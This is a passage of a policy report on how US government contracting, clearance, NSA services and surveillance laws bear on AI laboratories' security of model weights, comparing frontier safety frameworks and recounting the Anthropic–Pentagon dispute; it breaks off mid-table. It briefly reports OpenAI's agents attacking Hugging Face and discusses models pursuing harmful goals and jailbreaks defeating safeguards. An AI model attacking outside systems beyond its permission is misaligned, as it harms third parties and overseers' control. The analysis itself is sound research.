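Defenders of certification reply that ordinary controls, such as encryption and login checks, hinder every intruder. Several Level 3 requirements, including authenticating every device before it connects and hunting for hidden intruders, would also hinder domestic attackers.

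Suppliers' behavior during the pause gives the reply some support. In a survey by the security company Redspin, 78.2 percent of respondents were continuing toward certification or already had Level 2 certification from an outside assessor (MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*). Depending on the technology or activity, 75.4 to 84.4 percent reported no change in security spending. However, the companies' underlying contractual duties had not changed, and many answered to larger contractors that still wanted certificates.

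The survey is weaker evidence that certification makes companies safer. Three-quarters of respondents saw value in Level 2 beyond qualifying for contracts, and 58.3 percent of that group, or about 44 percent of all respondents, cited better security. These are suppliers' opinions, and the survey didn't measure how many attacks they stopped. Redspin's vice president is also a certified CMMC assessor, so the company has an interest in the result.

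The reply is right about the controls but rests on two assumptions. The first is that the controls surround the weights, but the example shows that they don't have to. A military contract could still improve the protection of the training cluster, even though no rule mentions the cluster, because a laboratory will often find it simpler to run one login system and one monitoring team for the whole company. The more completely a laboratory separates its government business, the less of this benefit it should expect.

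The other assumption is that the intruder has no help from the people who run the controls. Encryption fails if an official, a contractor or the laboratory itself hands over the key, and only someone who can read the logs can use them to detect a theft. Threat hunting works less well if the hunters rely on warnings from the government that sent the intruder. A laboratory can address some of these weaknesses by holding its own keys, keeping a separate copy of its logs and buying intelligence from several sources. An assessor who trusts the government has no reason to ask for these measures, so the laboratory would have to adopt them on its own initiative.

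## What a defense supplier must open to the government

CMMC and FedRAMP govern how a supplier protects the government's information, while other requirements let the government examine the supplier itself. A standard contract clause gives the Pentagon access to a supplier's computers after a breach of its systems. A company that handles classified work must let the government inspect it and vet its executives. The NSA also offers suppliers free security services, one of which sends the agency a record of the sites their computers look up. None of these requires a laboratory to hand over model weights, but the government can learn something from each about how the laboratory protects them.

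### Seventy-two hours after a break-in

DFARS 252.204-7012, a contract clause in the Pentagon's supplement to the federal procurement rules, applies to unclassified systems that handle "covered defense information", roughly the controlled unclassified information (CUI) involved in a contract. The Pentagon reorganized the supplement in February 2026 but left the incident-reporting duties unchanged, according to Miles & Stockbridge's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’*. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), issued in July, still requires officials to put the clause in contracts, including those for commercial services, unless they are buying only off-the-shelf items.

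If a laboratory finds an intruder on the few servers where it keeps Pentagon documents, the clause *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024) requires it to do five things.

1. Investigation. The laboratory identifies the computers, data and user accounts that the intruder compromised. It has to check the document servers and any other system on its network that the intruder may have reached.
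2. Report. It reports the incident to the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering it.
3. Malware. It sends any malicious software that it isolates to the Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center.
4. Evidence. It keeps images (complete copies) of the affected systems, and the relevant records of network traffic, for at least 90 days after the report so that the Pentagon can ask for them.
5. Access. If the Pentagon asks, it provides any further information or equipment that a forensic analysis requires.

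These duties can extend to the laboratory's commercial systems. If the intruder may have moved from the document servers to the training cluster, the laboratory has to examine the cluster and preserve images of the affected machines. An image of a storage server could contain the model weights, possibly encrypted. The laboratory's lawyers could resist handing it over, because the clause defines "media" as devices that hold covered defense information. But the duty to give access for forensic analysis covers whatever is necessary for the analysis, even equipment that holds no such information.

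A laboratory that isolates its training cluster from covered systems avoids most of these obligations. If a thief took the model weights from that cluster without touching a covered system, the clause would not normally require a report unless the incident impaired support that the contract designates as critical to military operations.

The clause sets fairly loose limits on how the Pentagon may use what it receives. Officials must protect a supplier's trade secrets against unauthorized use or release, but they may share them outside the Pentagon for counterintelligence, law enforcement or national security purposes, or to help others deal with an attack. The incident report counts as information created for the Pentagon, so officials may also use it for "any other lawful Government purpose or activity", subject to other legal restrictions. The rules on release outside the Pentagon do not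 stop officials from giving a report to the NSA, because the NSA is part of the Pentagon.

The clause has no exception for a laboratory that suspects a US agency of the intrusion, so the laboratory would have three days to tell the Pentagon what it had found. If the NSA were responsible, its parent department would learn that the intrusion had been detected. If the intruder were Chinese, the same report could bring useful help. Reporting also carries less risk because officials are not allowed to treat a report by itself as proof of inadequate security.

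### Inspections and vetted executives

A facility clearance is an official finding that a company may have access to classified information. Under eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures*, the company must name a senior manager accountable for security, a facility security officer and an official responsible for insider threats. The government investigates all three, and they must be US citizens except in unusual circumstances. The eligibility rule in eCFR also requires the company to supply any documents the government requests during the application, by the deadlines it sets.

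The government can extend the vetting to anyone else with power over the company, such as a director or majority owner, or let the board pass a formal resolution excluding that person from classified information. The resolution must state that the person's position would not enable them to harm the company's performance of classified contracts. A board could say that more easily about a passive investor than about an active founder.

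Clearance also gives the government access to records about employees. The company must run an insider threat program to gather and report signs that someone may leak or steal information. During an official investigation, it must arrange private interviews with employees and supply relevant personnel, supervisory and security files.

Inspectors usually give notice but may arrive unannounced. They decide how often to visit and may examine "all areas and receptacles under the control of the contractor". The company must also inspect itself at least once a year and keep the report for the inspectors. It must take part in the government's reviews to keep its clearance.

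The main limit on the reviews is their purpose, which is to check that the company protects classified information. Inspectors must try to avoid unnecessary intrusion into employees' personal effects, and they may assess the handling of controlled unclassified information (CUI) only under certain conditions. The section has no separate rule on how the government may later use what inspectors learn, though other laws may restrict that use.

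An inspector would struggle to justify searching commercial machines that hold nothing classified, even though "all areas," read literally, would include a training cluster at a cleared site. The clearance affects the commercial business more easily through people, because the vetted executives run the whole company and a cleared engineer may work on both government and commercial models. Personnel records that help a security team spot a disloyal employee could also help an intelligence agency choose someone to recruit.

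The senior manager must also consider classified threat reports when making decisions, but secrecy rules prevent the manager from sharing them with security staff who lack clearance.

### Free security from the NSA

The NSA's cybersecurity services are voluntary, and the Pentagon pays for them. According to the NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services*, any company, including a subcontractor, can enroll in one or more of the four services if it has an active Pentagon contract or access to non-public Pentagon information.

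- Protective DNS checks the names of websites and other services that a company's computers try to reach. It blocks known malicious ones, using commercial lists and one from the NSA.
- Attack surface management identifies a company's internet-facing machines and scans them for weaknesses. The company receives a list of problems in order of priority, so the NSA's team also knows where those weaknesses are.
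- Threat intelligence collaboration gives the company's analysts a secure channel for receiving non-public warnings. They can send questions and feedback to the NSA.
- Autonomous penetration testing uses an AI platform to attack a company's internal network, simulating an outsider or a malicious insider. It is intended for small businesses, and the NSA does not specify in its description whether it receives the results.

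Protective DNS provides the steadiest flow of data. The NSA receives suppliers' lookup records and runs its own analysis to study how foreign states target the defense industry (NSA, 2024). By May 2024, the service was processing 70 million lookups a day, and more than 1,000 partners had signed up for the NSA center's services. The NSA quotes the center's chief, Kristina Walter, as calling industry "just as important in painting our threat pictures" as government partners.

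Lookup records show which names a company's computers looked up, but not what the computers sent or received. They could show that a laboratory had begun using a new data supplier, but would not contain the laboratory's model weights or its customers' chats. If the laboratory sent every lookup through the service, the records would cover its commercial side too. The laboratory could avoid this by enrolling only the network that handles government work.

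Bailey Bickley, who leads the NSA's work with defense suppliers, told ClearanceJobs that the agency signs a non-disclosure agreement with each partner. Partners don't have to report incidents to the center, although their contractual duties still apply. In its descriptions of the services, the NSA does not say how long it keeps lookup records or whether its own hacking teams may see them. The individual agreements may cover both points.

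This exchange is worthwhile for a laboratory that fears only foreign intelligence services, because the warnings draw on the NSA's own signals intelligence, which commercial security firms cannot normally supply. A laboratory that also fears the NSA would worry more about the lookup records than the external scan, because outsiders cannot easily collect those records, while any capable attacker can scan machines that face the internet. The NSA's list of malicious sites is also unlikely to include those that its own operators use.

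### Which laboratories have accepted these duties

Anthropic is the clearest case, because its Top Secret facility clearance means that it accepted the vetting and inspections that come with one.

OpenAI and xAI have advertised engineers with security clearances, and Google has a cloud authorized for Top Secret work, so all three companies, or their subsidiaries that do the government work, probably hold facility clearances. This evidence does not prove it, because the government approves individuals, companies and computer systems separately.

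It is also unclear whether the incident clause applies to the four laboratories' Pentagon work, because the parties have not published the full terms of their other transaction agreements. A laboratory working under a larger contractor could also be bound, because contractors must pass the clause on to subcontractors who handle covered defense information.

All four laboratories qualified for the NSA's services when they signed with the Pentagon in 2025, but this does not show that any enrolled. The NSA's 2024 account gives the number of its partners but does not list them, and it identifies the owner of one small manufacturer only as "Mike T."

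### Orders that can reach any company

A laboratory that never sells to the military can still receive several kinds of government order. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies compel American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners believed to be abroad. The agencies can require phone companies and internet providers to give access to the internet's main cables, and email providers to supply messages from a particular address (Grayer, *FISA*, 2026). The program has nearly 350,000 targets a year (KIOS, *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan*, 2026) and also collects Americans' messages to and from those targets.

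Congress last renewed Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act for a full term in April 2024, through the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act. That act widened the definition of a service provider to include other companies with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, with exceptions for places such as hotels, homes and restaurants. A laboratory that stores foreign users' conversations with a chatbot probably fits this definition and may have fitted the older one. The company that houses its servers may fit too, in which case an agency could approach that company instead.

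Section 702 could expose a foreign user's chats to the government, but it is a poor legal basis for demanding model weights, because the weights are not a target's communications.

Section 702 of FISA lapsed on 12 June 2026 after two short extensions. Some phone carriers had warned that they might stop cooperating because continued collection could expose them to lawsuits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (2026). Collection has continued because a special court approved a one-year certification in March, and providers must still comply (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026). The existing court orders run until 17 March 2027, according to Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026).

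In November, the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore and extend the law. Opponents want agencies to get a warrant before searching the collected data for Americans' messages. As of 18 November, Congress had not decided whether to add the renewal to the annual defense bill.

A national security letter is a narrower demand that the FBI can issue without a judge's prior approval. Letters to communications companies cover subscriber details and records of who contacted whom, but not the content of messages. The FBI can also forbid the company to reveal the letter, and the company can challenge that secrecy order in court. Such a letter might help the FBI identify the person behind an account, but it would not give the agency the model.

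The Defense Production Act of 1950 is more relevant to model weights because it concerns what companies make. Its strongest powers let the president require a company to accept orders for national defense and fill them first. *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) argues that presidents of both parties have turned the law into a general tool of economic intervention.

In an executive order of October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the most powerful models to report who held their weights and how they protected them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Pentagon later threatened to use the act against Anthropic, but it is unsettled whether the act could force a laboratory to surrender weights or retrain a model.

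Congress grants the Defense Production Act's compulsory powers for limited periods, so a laboratory would first have to check whether they were in force. Trump's use of the act in June 2026 to expand munitions production does not show whether they were, because he relied on a section about voluntary agreements with industry, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

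### What supplier status adds

The table sets the duties of a supplier beside the powers that apply to any company.

| Route | Depends on government work? | What the government can obtain | Reach into the commercial side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident clause | Yes | Incident reports, malware, system images, forensic access | Systems that an intruder may have reached |
| Facility clearance | Yes | Vetting of executives, personnel records, inspections | Mainly through shared staff and managers |
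| NSA services | Yes, and voluntary | Lookup records, lists of external weaknesses | Depends on which networks the company enrolls |
| Section 702 | No | Communications of foreign targets | Users' chats and other messages |
| National security letters | No | Subscriber and contact records | User accounts |
| Defense Production Act | No | Priority orders and some information | Potentially the model itself, though the extent is disputed |

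Section 702 and national security letters mainly give the government information about a laboratory's users, and the Defense Production Act could affect its products. Supplier status also gives the government information about the laboratory's defenses, including how an earlier intruder got in, who holds sensitive jobs and where the network is weak. These details would be valuable to an agency planning a break-in but of little use to one that could rely on a court order or a contract. Of these three routes to a laboratory's models, supplier status therefore helps most with a break-in, apart from any access that the contract itself grants.

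The advantage may be small, because an agency in RAND's top class of attackers could probably discover much of this on its own, and the Pentagon receives system images only after an incident. A laboratory can also limit what it exposes by isolating the training cluster and declining the NSA's services, but it would then lose warnings about foreign intelligence services, which are more likely to target it.

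## What the laboratories have published about state attackers

Each of the four laboratories publishes a framework that covers the most serious dangers of its models and how it protects their weights. Three have aimed their security at thieves who do not work for any government, which leaves out both Chinese intelligence and the NSA. Anthropic has since recommended defenses against powerful states, but does not say which states. Anthropic left the US government off its list of attackers before it had a military partner, and has kept it off since the Pentagon stopped buying from the company.

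### Misuse of a model and intrusion into a laboratory

A government misuses a model when it uses an account or a contract to do something the laboratory forbids, such as when an Iranian official asks Claude for help with surveillance. Misuse differs from intrusion, in which a government breaks into the laboratory's systems, for example when an Iranian hacker gets into Anthropic's training cluster.

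A laboratory can often use its own records to detect misuse of its models and close the account. A skilled intruder tries to leave no record, so a laboratory may know much more about governments that misuse its models than about governments that have tried to steal them.

The frameworks deal with both problems, but their security sections mainly concern theft. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve companies' frameworks by the model evaluator METR, describes the purpose of weight security as keeping out "unauthorized actors". A government with a suitable contract is authorized, and one with a valid court order arguably is too, so security sections that use this definition cover intrusion but not compulsion or contractual access.

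### Attackers and security targets

The table lists the main versions that set or changed a security target or the attackers it covers, and compares their dates with those of each laboratory's work for the Pentagon. The row for Anthropic 3.0 quotes the latest version, 3.4, from July 2026.

| Framework | Timing | Attackers covered | Security target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Three weeks before the Palantir partnership | Non-state attackers | ASL-3 security standard |
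| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Two months before the direct Pentagon agreement | Non-state attackers, without sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | ASL-3 security standard |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | The month before the Pentagon ordered Claude's removal | For the most capable models, "top-tier states" and insiders up to the CEO | Roughly RAND SL4, as a recommendation to the industry |
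| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Two months before the direct Pentagon contract | Not the trigger: controls depend on what the model can do | Security controls for models with "High" capability |
| Google 2.0, February 2025 | Five months before the 2025 Pentagon agreement | Depends on the security level for each capability | A recommended level for each dangerous capability |
| Google 3.1, April 2026 | The month of the classified agreement | For misuse risks, insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers | "Security Level 2+", above RAND SL2 |
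| xAI, August 2025 | Five weeks after the Pentagon agreement | "A motivated non-state actor" | Preventing theft of critical model information |

None of the attackers in the table is a named country. Most of these framework versions are not designed to stop any state, so they have no reason to list particular ones, and the US government's absence from them is weak evidence of how the laboratory views it.

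### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released on 15 October 2024, required ASL-3 safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make weapons of mass destruction. ASL-3 is a tier above the ASL-2 safeguards of Anthropic's earlier models, and its security measures protect model weights from non-state adversaries.

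On the same day, Anthropic (2026) described its planned controls on a page it has since updated. Employees would need a colleague's approval to reach the weights, and their access would be temporary. Anthropic would also sweep its offices for listening devices and plant fake weights to expose intruders. These measures would hinder intelligence services as well as criminals. Many were already in place, so the Palantir partnership, announced three weeks later, cannot have caused those.

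Anthropic narrowed the standard in May 2025. It had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning the most skilled employees working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders, as well as sophisticated insiders who act on their own.

Anthropic reasoned that the weapons danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak (a technique that reliably defeats those safeguards) was more likely to cause this than theft of the model's weights. Few employees could steal the weights anyway, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

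This explanation covers the risk of weapons but not a state's other reasons to steal a model, and recruiting an employee would be an obvious way to steal one. But the exclusion applies whether Beijing or Washington recruited the employee, so it does not look like a favor to a customer.

Anthropic put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect that same month. Its activation report lists limits on how fast data can leave its systems, rules requiring two people to authorize access, and controls on the software that employees' machines can run. These measures probably made it somewhat harder for a state to steal from Anthropic, even though the company's standard did not promise protection against state attackers.

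### Version 3 and "top-tier states"

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. It replaced lists of required controls with arguments that a developer should be able to make about a model's safety. The most demanding set of arguments applies to AI that can automate or greatly speed up the work of leading research teams in fields such as weapons development, energy and AI itself.

For such models, Anthropic recommends that a developer be able to show that no group of users, "including those backed by top-tier states", becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This covers both misuse of the product and theft of the weights. The recommended security is roughly RAND's SL4, one level below the one meant for the most capable states, so it may not stop the attackers Anthropic has in mind. The related passage on novel chemical and biological weapons allows some adjustment, because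 the right level there depends on the strongest plausible attackers.

Anthropic also says it "cannot commit to following" its recommendations "unilaterally", because a careful developer might fall behind competitors with weaker protections. Its own plan does include ambitious research into security against "the world's best-resourced attackers". According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic had started two "moonshot" projects by April 2026.

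The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed the mention of SL4 and of insiders up to the CEO, but called the document "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". The research organization GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, preferred honesty about these limits to promises a company would not keep, but worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments. Version 3 is therefore better evidence of which attackers Anthropic thinks about than of which it can stop.

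Two passages in the policy matter for the home government, although Anthropic does not connect either of them with it.

The first says that security should be strong enough to stop the strongest plausible attackers "who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime". Parties bound by such a regime therefore need not treat one another as threats, whatever their nationality. An American agency outside the regime would count as an attacker if it might plausibly steal the weights, but Anthropic does not discuss whether any agency might.

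The other passage calls for controls to stop even the chief executive from bypassing the rules on internal use. These controls would also hinder an official who privately persuaded the chief executive to run a forbidden task or release a modified model, but they would do little against a court order addressed to the company.

### Google, xAI and OpenAI

Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Google DeepMind (2025) added a recommended security level for each dangerous capability in version 2.0, to identify where preventing the theft of model weights mattered most. Version 3.0 followed in September 2025.

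*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from April 2026, requires stronger security for models that people could misuse. Its new Security Level 2+ adds protection from insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's second level. Google signed its classified Pentagon agreement that same month, but the new level does not look like something a military customer asked for, because the Pentagon would worry most about foreign intelligence services, which the added measures do not target.

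xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and a final version that August. The final version claimed that xAI's security was good enough to stop "a motivated non-state actor". *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* disputed this. The critique pointed out that Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, had said a week later that an engineer had taken xAI's entire code repository. An outside criminal could bribe or trick an employee, so a company that is very vulnerable to insiders is vulnerable to outsiders too. If the critique is right, xAI had work to do before it could usefully plan for any government.

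xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), published in June, covers the risk that malicious users will attack systems important to national security. The government is among the potential victims here.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework starts from what a model can do. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of version 2, the framework requires security controls when a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry, in cybersecurity, or in improving AI itself. In May 2026, OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it complies with California and EU rules, but still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

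A trigger based on capability is sensible, because a more dangerous model needs better protection whoever wants to steal it. But an outsider cannot tell from the trigger alone how capable an attacker the controls should stop, or whether OpenAI's security team counts the NSA as a possible attacker.

### The countries in Anthropic's misuse reports

Anthropic names countries much more readily when it writes about misuse. Its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report is Anthropic's third since March 2025, according to Mint's *AI for bioweapons?*.

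Prothom Alo's *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* describes a group whose methods were consistent with those of Midnight Blizzard, which the US government has linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group used Claude at nearly every stage of attacks on Ukrainian officials, soldiers and diplomats through phishing, hotel Wi-Fi and WhatsApp.

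Financial Express' *Iran used Claude AI to target US Navy warships?* covers three Iranian cases. In one, a group linked to Iran used Claude to analyze public data, including satellite photographs, and recommend American naval targets. In another, Anthropic banned 16 accounts that it associated with Iranian paramilitary and domestic security bodies.

*Maga az Anthropic adott ki közleményt arról, hogy próbálták „rosszindulatú szereplők” biológiai* (2026), from the Hungarian news site 444, lists further countries, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* adds the names of two Chinese AI companies. The table combines these accounts.

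| Country | Activity in the September 2026 report |
|---|---|
| China | Surveillance of Uyghurs in Syria and of domestic critics; weapons software; copying of Claude's abilities by Moonshot and DeepSeek |
| Russia | Suspected state espionage against Ukraine; propaganda; weapons software |
| Iran | Research on American naval targets; profiling of Israelis and Jewish organizations; propaganda |
| Yemen | Weapons software |
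| Malaysia and Bangladesh | Propaganda campaigns |

These cases extend beyond America's adversaries. Malaysia and Bangladesh are not hostile to the United States, and the offenders also include commercial spyware vendors, whose industry sells to both friendly and hostile governments. Anthropic withheld the countries in its five biological cases because it was unsure what the researchers intended. American warships appear among the targets, but the table includes no American operations.

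That may mean little, because Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts on classified networks and so could not investigate them. The Pentagon's terms also permitted offensive cyber operations by January 2026, so an American military hacker could have used Claude with permission for work that would have led Anthropic to ban a Russian military hacker's account.

Anthropic's rules and the evidence available to it also make foreign cases easier to find than American ones. Anthropic does not serve Russia, China or North Korea, among other places, so anyone who gets access from there has already broken its rules. It can also compare suspicious activity with descriptions of foreign hacking groups published by the US government and others, while public descriptions of American operations are much rarer.

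Anthropic shares some findings with the authorities, so the US government is probably a partner in this work. It would be unusual for Anthropic to accuse an American agency in a report based on that cooperation.

### Statements that come closest to naming the home government

The phrase "top-tier states" is the closest any of the four frameworks in the table comes to including the US government. Taken literally, it covers the United States, whose cyber operations RAND uses to illustrate what the most capable states can do. But most readers will probably think of China first, and Anthropic's public warnings make that more likely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named China when he warned of foreign spies targeting AI laboratories, according to AiNews.

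Anthropic has been more direct about misuse by its own government. It refused to drop its limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude, citing mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Financial Express quotes its argument that some uses of AI could "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values". OpenAI similarly warned in its July 2026 principles that powerful AI could concentrate power in the hands of any government.

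These statements concern misuse by a customer, not a break-in. But if a laboratory refuses an agency a particular use of its model, the agency has a motive to obtain the model another way. Anthropic's complaint therefore describes a possible reason for a break-in, although it does not mention break-ins.

### Before, during and after Anthropic's military work

If a laboratory did not name its home government as a possible attacker before it had a defense contract, the contract cannot have caused the omission. Anthropic is the best test case because it has published versions from before, during and after its Pentagon work.

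Anthropic was already treating the government as a partner in 2023, when it proposed in *Frontier Model Security* that laboratories share information with government agencies, as banks and other operators of critical infrastructure do, to guard against "highly resourced malicious cyber actors". Its October 2024 policy limited the ASL-3 standard to protection against non-state attackers. By then, Anthropic had loosened its rules for some government agencies but had not yet announced its partnership with Palantir.

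While working for the military, Anthropic first narrowed its list of attackers by excluding more insiders, then widened it in version 3.0. It published the wider recommendations while still supplying the Pentagon, so having a military customer did not stop it from writing about insiders up to the chief executive or from recommending SL4.

The Pentagon ordered the removal of Claude in March 2026. Anthropic has revised its policy four times since February, most recently in July, without naming any country as an attacker. Its continued silence after losing the Pentagon's business suggests, though not conclusively, that the business was not the main reason for that silence. Anthropic may have hoped to win the work back, and its legal fight with the government gave it other reasons to choose its words carefully.

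The other laboratories offer weaker tests.

- OpenAI published the first version of its framework on 18 December 2023, three weeks before it dropped its ban on military use. OpenAI (2023) presented it as a way to protect against catastrophic risks from increasingly powerful models. Such a document could easily leave out a particular intruder without anyone having decided to avoid the subject.
- Google has no version from before its first defense work, since it was working on Project Maven by 2018, six years before its first framework. One can compare only the versions before and after the 2025 agreement.
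- xAI had a draft five months before its Pentagon agreement. The critique of its final version identified the removal of test thresholds as the biggest change between the two, which suggests that the list of attackers was not the main thing xAI revised.

The same comparison does not work for Anthropic's misuse reports, because the first appeared in March 2025, after Claude had reached classified networks.

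### Stronger models, foreign copying and new laws

The laboratories' explanations for changing their frameworks mostly concern their models. OpenAI tightened its internal controls in August 2026 after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and after early tests of a new model called Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both as the reasons for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company could not rule out that Astra had reached its highest level of cyber capability.

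According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI's new measures included stricter limits on network access and permissions, and the company was preparing another version of its framework. The measures were meant to contain OpenAI's own models, but limits on what can leave a research system also obstruct outside thieves. A laboratory that adds such limits because it fears what its AI might do may therefore also become harder for any government to steal from.

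Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) places one of its sections on protecting model weights within its analysis of models that might pursue harmful goals of their own.

Copying by foreign companies is another plausible cause. Distillation means collecting a model's answers in bulk and using them to train a rival. In October 2024 Anthropic removed protection against distillation from the security standard for its less capable models, because those models had not reached dangerous capability levels. By September 2026 it was publicly accusing Chinese companies of distillation by name. This change concerns competitors' behavior and could have happened without any influence from the Pentagon.

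Competition and the law have also shaped the frameworks. Anthropic said that other companies had not adopted similar limits, as its old policy had assumed they would, and that the federal government had turned against regulation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* adds that one company acting alone could not achieve strong protection against misuse by states, and that Anthropic had hoped to work with governments on this protection. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to address laws in California and the European Union.

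Anthropic published version 3.0 on the day that Amodei met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who was threatening to end the company's Pentagon contract. Duffy and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, reported for CNN that it was unclear whether the two events were related.

At least part of the package predates the meeting. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* shows that by 19 February the company had set a goal of testing its safeguards well enough to "stay ahead of even state-sponsored threat actors". The wider dispute had already begun, so it could still have had some influence. But the rewrite's main concession was to drop a promise to pause development under certain conditions, whereas the Pentagon was demanding looser limits on surveillance and weapons.

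### How contracts could prolong the silence

A contract could still make it harder for a laboratory to start naming its home government. Under Anthropic's policy, the official responsible for implementing it checks whether major contracts are consistent with it. The policy also allows the company to remove material from its public risk reports to comply with "national security restrictions, or contractual obligations with third parties".

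Suppose Anthropic's security team concluded, partly from something it learned through classified work, that an American agency might try to copy the company's model weights. Secrecy rules could stop Anthropic from publishing that evidence. Even if the evidence weren't classified, a contract could restrict what the company revealed about a customer's systems. The public would see a general reference to state attackers, as it does now.

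Since July 2026, Anthropic has had to disclose each removal from a report and try to explain it briefly. It must also share the complete report with at least 200 employees. This would make it harder to hide a threat from the whole company, but the public explanation could be as vague as "national security". Outside reviewers may see nearly everything except material that the law forbids Anthropic to share or that would endanger its legal rights. Classified evidence about an American agency could therefore stay hidden from them too.

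## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's published frameworks do not list the US government as a possible attacker. In March 2026, however, the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in response to the company's refusal to let the military use Claude for every lawful purpose. The designation marks a supplier as a danger to military systems and lets officials exclude its products from those systems and from military contracts. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other.

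### Two exceptions to "all lawful uses"

In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a version of Claude for GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses", a demand that became standard for AI suppliers the following January. According to the undisputed facts set out by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a human decision.

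Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, from December 2025 to early March 2026. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons on technical grounds, because Claude could not yet do the job reliably and a mistake could be grave. A more reliable model might remove that objection.

His objection to mass surveillance was partly technical too, because Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But he argued that AI also allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency could lawfully buy location records and use a model to combine them with other data into a profile of every person in a city. A supplier is well placed to judge what its product can do reliably, but it has a weaker claim to decide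 that the law is inadequate, which is normally a matter for Congress.

According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders suggested at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to request an exception to a red line. He later described this as a demand for an "approval role" in operational decisions. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. An officer could still reasonably object that a lawful operation might have to wait for a company to respond. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept Anthropic's terms.

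Both sides also argued in public. In a January essay, Amodei called for "bright red lines" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism", and in February he discussed the subject with The New York Times. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

### The ultimatum and the orders of 27 February

Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic representatives on 24 February. According to Sarah Heck, the company's head of policy, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He added that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. The government did not dispute her account.

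Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. He said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions.

The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that it is essential to national security. The second threat was to compel Anthropic to provide services, and Heck's account mentions no demand for the model weights. Because the government chose designation instead, the courts did not have to decide whether the act could force a laboratory to remove its restrictions.

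On 26 February, Amodei said that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said that Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation.

The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and others that relied on it six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate the company and barred military contractors, suppliers and partners from "any commercial activity" with it. Taken literally, his order would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer with a military contract from using Claude for payroll.

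Agencies acted quickly on these orders, which Trump and Hegseth had posted on social media. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and the Treasury said it was ending all use of Anthropic's products. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, issued stop-work orders to the company.

### Two letters under two laws

Anthropic received two designation letters on 4 March, both dated 3 March (Mondaq). Each relied on a different law. The table compares the laws and what happened to each designation in court.

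| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
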